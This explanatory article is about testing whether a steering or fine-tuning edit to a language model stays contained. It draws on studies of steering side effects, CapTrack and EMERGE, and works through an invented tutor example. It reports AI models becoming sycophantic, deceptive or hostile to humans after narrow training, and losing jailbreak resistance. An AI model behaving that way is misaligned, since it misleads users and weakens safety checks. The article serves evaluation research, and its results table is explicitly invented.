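Ong and colleagues found that when steering towards one trait increases another, steering towards the second often doesn't increase the first. Among pairs of traits with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) also reports asymmetric effects between behaviors such as refusal and sycophancy, in models with up to 70 billion parameters.

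The similarity between two steering directions is the same whichever one is applied, so it can't predict that steering along A raises B while steering along B lowers A. In the cross-effect data, the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation. This agrees with Raj's finding that overlap between directions poorly predicts the size of a side effect.

Ong and colleagues tried a different method, which needs only ordinary replies from the unsteered model. First, they learned a map W that estimates how a change at one layer will look a few layers later. Then they trained a probe r for each behavior, which recognizes that behavior from the later activations. For a steering direction v, the predicted side effect on a behavior is

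predicted effect = (Wv) · r

A positive result means steering should strengthen the behavior, and a negative result means steering should weaken it. The researchers tested these predictions on behaviors whose side effects they had left out when tuning the method. Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the predicted direction was right 68% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

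The forecast is clearly better than guessing, but its advantage over plain similarity in predicting direction could be due to chance. Similarity got the direction right 66% to 75% of the time on the same task. The new method did rank side effects better overall, and it can make predictions for behaviors that nobody has managed to steer.

It was worse at finding the largest side effects. The flagged pairs included only 18% to 23% of them. Knowing which behaviors tend to change under any steering predicted the size of side effects better. A developer could use these forecasts to choose what to test first, but would still need to test the unflagged behaviors.

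## What evidence would support a claim that an edit is contained?

Suppose the developer of a homework tutor fine-tunes its model on agreeable replies and wants to claim that the edit is contained. An unchanged MMLU score supports only a small part of that claim. The developer also needs direct tests of behavior, limits on acceptable change set in advance, and controls that help explain any change.

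### Deciding what may change

The developer first writes down what the edit should change and what it should leave the same. The tutor should sound warmer, thank students for trying and be more patient with repeated questions. It should still give the same grades, point out the same mistakes and refuse the same requests. Under this description, if a weak essay deserves 4 out of 10, the tutor may praise the student's effort but must still give a 4 and say that the argument lacks evidence.

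Another developer could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, for example by accepting softer grades for young children. But every developer has to draw it before seeing the results, because otherwise they could explain away any unwanted change as part of the trait. They also need to set the largest acceptable change for each behavior, as in an equivalence test. Here the limit is 2 points for MMLU and 5 for everything else, though 5 would be far too loose for a behavior like recognizing a medical emergency.

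### Tests near the trait and far from it

Some behaviors are related to agreeableness because they require the model to disappoint someone. Others have no obvious connection to it, and testing them could reveal unexpected effects of the edit.

| Behavior | Distance from the trait | Prompt that could bring out a change | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Near | A weak essay that the student is proud of | Passing grades |
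| Correcting errors | Near | A false claim, from a calm student and from an upset one | Replies that say the claim is wrong |
| Refusing | Near | A harmful request, with and without a jailbreak | Refusals |
| Political answers | Far | A left-leaning statement about taxes or immigration | Replies that agree |
| Risk advice | Far | A plan to put all one's savings into a single stock | Replies that name the main risk |
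| Coding style | Far | A request for a short function | Functions that follow a fixed style guide |

Each behavior needs more than one benchmark. In every model that Tang and colleagues steered against sycophancy, at least two of the three safety benchmarks moved in opposite directions. For the tutor, a second test of error correction could have the student insist that a correct answer from the model is wrong.

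The original and edited models should answer the same prompts, and whoever compares the replies should not know which model wrote each one. The developer should also count how many answers flip between the two models, and compare that with the number that flip between two runs of the original model.

### What each control isolates

Comparing the edited model with the original shows whether behavior changed. To find out why, the developer needs further versions of the model.

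One control is a model trained on the same conversations for the same length of time, but with ordinary replies that lack the trait, like the no-tone models in the dispute over warmth. Comparing it with the edited model separates the effect of the tone from the effect of the conversations and the training itself.

Steering involves no training data, so it needs a different control, which is to steer the model in a random direction. This separates the effect of the trait from the general effect of disturbing the model. The random direction must have the same length as the trait direction, because a longer one would disturb the model more. Ong and colleagues found that random steering had almost no effect, but they checked only six combinations of direction and behavior. A developer should try several random directions, since any one could overlap with a behavior that matters.

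The developer can test the opposite trait by training a disagreeable version of the tutor on the same conversations. If agreeable training makes the tutor correct fewer mistakes and disagreeable training makes it correct more, tone is probably responsible. If both versions correct fewer, general damage becomes more likely. This second result is not conclusive, because a trait and its opposite can have the same side effect. In Raj's experiment, hallucination rose whichever way the models were steered.

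Testing an edit at several strengths helps show whether a side effect is real, because one that grows steadily with the strength of the edit is unlikely to be a fluke. It may also reveal a strength at which the side effect is tolerable. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes steering a Llama model at strengths from −1 (away from seeking a relationship with the user) to 1 (towards it). Each full unit raised the model's rating for this trait by 2.39 points, while most benchmarks stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered score.

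Testing an edit at only its two extreme strengths can be misleading. Ong and colleagues tested five strengths and found that a straight line described most effects well. But it clearly failed for 12% to 23% of the groups of replies they checked, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A developer can vary the strength of a fine-tuned edit by blending the fine-tuned model's weights with the original's in different proportions.

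Feng and colleagues steered a model towards nervousness at several strengths. They also measured carelessness, because the directions for the two traits were strongly correlated (0.60). Carelessness changed less than nervousness, which they took as evidence that the steering was well targeted. But a side effect can be smaller than the intended effect and still exceed a developer's limit.

### A sample set of results

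The numbers in this table are invented. Each behavior has 600 prompts, and MMLU has its full 14,079 questions. "No trait" is the version trained on the same conversations with ordinary replies. The last two columns compare the agreeable version with the original. The 90% intervals assume that 4% to 24% of answers changed, depending on the test.

| Measure (%) | Original | No trait | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Change, 90% interval | Within the limit? |
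|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 67.7 | −0.5 to +0.3 | Yes |
| Replies that sound agreeable | 40 | 41 | 78 | 9 | Intended | Not applicable |
| Weak essays given a passing grade | 14 | 15 | 31 | 8 | +14 to +20 | No |
| Corrects a calm student | 86 | 85 | 84 | 88 | −4 to 0 | Yes |
| Corrects an upset student | 81 | 79 | 63 | 84 | −21 to −15 | No |
| Refuses plain harmful requests | 94 | 92 | 92 | 93 | −3 to −1 | Yes |
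| Refuses harmful requests with a jailbreak | 71 | 62 | 61 | 63 | −13 to −7 | No |
| Agrees with left-leaning statements | 54 | 54 | 55 | 53 | −1 to +3 | Yes |
| Names the main risk in a plan | 77 | 76 | 73 | 78 | −7 to −1 | Unclear |
| Code follows the style guide | 88 | 87 | 87 | 88 | −3 to +1 | Yes |

The full table shows three changes well beyond the limit, and they don't all have the same cause. Someone who saw only the MMLU row would conclude that the edit had affected only the target trait.

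The tutor now passes more than twice as many weak essays and lets more mistakes stand when a student is upset. The no-trait version shows hardly any of either change, and the disagreeable version changes in the opposite direction, so the agreeable tone is the likely cause. The developer might fix this by adding training examples in which the tutor is kind but still corrects the student. Testing the tutor only with calm students would have missed the problem with corrections.

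Resistance to jailbreaks fell by about the same amount in all three fine-tuned versions, so making the replies less warm would do little to restore it. The developer could try adding refusal examples to the training data and rerunning the tests.

The result for risk advice is unclear because the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable losses. Testing on more prompts would narrow the interval. Until then, the developer can't claim that risk advice stayed the same, even though the measured drop of 4 points is below the limit.

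### CapTrack looks for changes in behavior as well as lost knowledge

A developer doesn't have to build every test from scratch. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, assembled a suite from 28 existing benchmarks, some of them adapted. They argue that research on forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during further training, has concentrated too much on factual knowledge. CapTrack groups its tests by three questions:

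- What can the model do when prompted well? This covers knowledge, reasoning and performance in other languages.
- What does it do by default? This covers refusals, completeness, length and formatting.
- How reliably does it carry out instructions? This covers output formats, use of tools and keeping to earlier commitments in a conversation.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on mixtures that included legal or medical data, and reported each score as a percentage change from the original model's. After legal training, the largest Qwen model's score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on an instruction-following test. But its score on multilingual tests fell by 16.4%, and its replies became less detailed, with a 4.3% drop in verbosity.

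Style changed much more in other models. Supervised fine-tuning on legal data reduced verbosity by 36% in the Llama models and 39% in the Gemma models. Knowledge and skills also fell, by 4% and 11%, mainly in mathematics and programming, so ordinary benchmarks would have caught part of the damage. Shorter replies aren't necessarily worse, and Thede and colleagues leave that judgment to the model's users.

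CapTrack also helps show whether one test can stand in for another after an edit, which correlations across different models can't settle. Thede and colleagues correlated the changes that training caused in different capabilities. The median absolute correlation was only 0.21, and two-thirds of the pairs were below 0.3. A small change on one test is therefore weak evidence about how much most of the others changed.

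The training method also mattered. With matched amounts and types of data, DPO caused an average loss of under 3%, compared with 12.7% for supervised fine-tuning. DPO isn't safe for every edit, though, since it badly damaged the larger Llama's exam scores in the agreeableness experiment. Blending the fine-tuned weights with the original weights reduced the losses but also undid some of the improvement on legal tasks.

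For the tutor, CapTrack would cover refusals, reply style and knowledge, but not flattery or political opinions. Its percentages should be read with care because they are relative changes, so a fall from 10% to 9% counts the same as a fall from 90% to 81%. Thede and colleagues trained models for professional subjects, so their results show what fine-tuning can change but don't establish what an agreeableness edit will change.

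### EMERGE compares harmful training with benign training

In November, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a test set that is closer to the tutor's problem. It tests for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Its 3,202 items cover eight behaviors: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy.

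Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they trained a control on the same prompts with good replies. They removed test items on subjects the training data covered, so a model trained on bad medical advice, for example, was not tested on medical questions. They also tracked capability, coherence and refusals.

If a model misbehaves at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, EMERGE defines the shift as

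shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The shift is the increase in the misbehavior rate divided by the largest increase possible. For example, a rise from 10% to 40% is a shift of 0.33. The measure can make changes look large when the original rate is high. Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive replies to 70% of the deception items, so an average rise of 12 points became a shift of about 0.4.

The harmful datasets caused an average shift of 0.23. The controls, which paired the same prompts with good replies, averaged −0.02, so the harm probably came from the content of the bad replies.

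The dataset most relevant to agreeableness trained models to be sycophantic. Averaged over the eight models, it caused a shift of 0.33 across five other behaviors: deception, dangerous content, hostility to humans, abuse and discrimination. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points on ARC and rose by 1.9 on GSM8K and 1.8 on an instruction-following test. The training data included science questions, so ARC was not a fully separate test, but none of the three scores indicated the side effects. Domingues and colleagues chose the most overt version of the sycophancy data, so we should not expect a mild edit for warmth to do this much harm.

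The three sycophancy tests in EMERGE also disagreed with one another. These are the average shifts across models and datasets:

| What the user does | Shift |
|---|---|
| States a political affiliation, then asks a political question | 0.25 |
| Asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer | 0.13 |
| Challenges a correct answer with "Are you sure?" | 0.01 |

Someone who used only the third test would have found no change. A single score for overall misalignment can also miss a change. A model trained on wrong mathematics scored zero on the eight questions that researchers commonly use to detect emergent misalignment, although the training shifted deception by 0.31.

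Qwen3-8B's average capability score rose by one point, but its share of coherent replies fell by 26.5 points. EMERGE excludes incoherent replies when it scores behavior, so the behavior shifts for this model describe only its coherent replies.

Sycophancy training failed to make one model, Qwen3.8-27B, more sycophantic. The edit still looked almost perfectly contained, with an average shift of 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may have had little effect because of the model's unusual architecture. A developer should therefore confirm that an edit worked before treating a lack of side effects as evidence that it is contained.

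### Is all this testing affordable?

Checking one edit takes less computing than a large study does. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 replies per model because they steered up to 67 behaviors, but each behavior took only 1,920. Based on the computing times they report, generating and scoring those 1,920 replies would take about three hours on one high-end processor. The eight behavior rows in the tutor's table would need 19,200 replies, one per prompt from each of four models.

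Training the control versions can cost more than running the tests. A developer on a small budget can start by comparing the original and edited models, which is enough to judge containment. If nothing has changed beyond the limits, the controls may be unnecessary. Otherwise, they help show how to fix the problem.

### Can a model judge be trusted?

Most of these tests need a judge to read free text, and the judge is usually another model. EMERGE used two, which agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Both agreed less with a human's labels, with a kappa of about 0.6 for each judge, and only 0.44 and 0.36 for deception, the behavior with the largest average shift. Those figures rest on a few dozen replies at most, but they are a reason to treat the exact size of the deception result with caution.

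If a judge is too strict with every reply, much of its error cancels when the developer compares the two models. The error won't cancel if the judge reacts to the edited trait. For example, a judge that favors friendly writing might credit a warm reply with a correction it doesn't contain.

Narrow questions reduce this risk. The answer to "Does the reply say that 75 is wrong?" depends less on the judge's taste than the answer to "How honest is this reply?" CapTrack uses narrow questions, and when Thede and colleagues compared judges, the measured changes typically varied by only 1.1 points. The developer should still have people label a sample from both models, including extra examples from the conditions where the results changed most.

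### Won't some tests fail by chance?

With enough tests, some differences will look significant even if the edit did nothing. Ong and colleagues tested 3,432 pairs of behaviors in the smallest Gemma model. At the usual 5% threshold, about 172 would have looked significant by chance, so they applied a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the effects they reported.

Correcting for multiple comparisons suits a search for side effects, but it would make containment too easy to claim. Equivalence tests avoid this problem. If the developer claims containment only when all eight behaviors pass, the claim can be wrong only if a behavior that changed too much passed its test. Each such behavior has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the combined claim needs no further correction. However, a harmless edit has more chances to fail when every behavior must pass, and the developer may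 need more prompts to avoid that.

### Stating a claim with limits

No finite set of tests can cover every behavior, and tests can miss rare failures even in the behaviors they cover. If a serious failure never appears in 600 independent replies, its true rate could still be about 0.5%, or 5,000 cases in a million similar conversations. Reading a random sample of paired replies without a checklist may reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, but it can't rule them out.

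The developer can still make a useful claim by naming what they tested and how large a change they could have missed. Ong and colleagues report, for example, that the smallest effect they could typically detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points on their four-point scale. For the invented results, an honest claim would be:

> We tested the agreeable tutor on 600 English prompts per behavior, at the strength we plan to release. Correction of calm students, refusal of plain harmful requests, agreement with left-leaning statements and coding style each changed by less than 5 points. The tutor passes weak essays 14 to 20 points more often than before, corrects upset students 15 to 21 points less often, and refuses harmful requests that contain a jailbreak 7 to 13 points less often. Its advice about risk may have worsened by up to 7 points. These ranges are 90% intervals. We did not test other languages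 or long conversations.

The tutor's edit does not meet the developer's definition of contained. If the developer fixes the three failures and settles the question about risk advice, they could say the edit is contained for the listed behaviors, within 5 points and under the tested conditions. They would need to repeat the tests after changing the edit's strength, the underlying model or the system prompt, because any of these could change the results.
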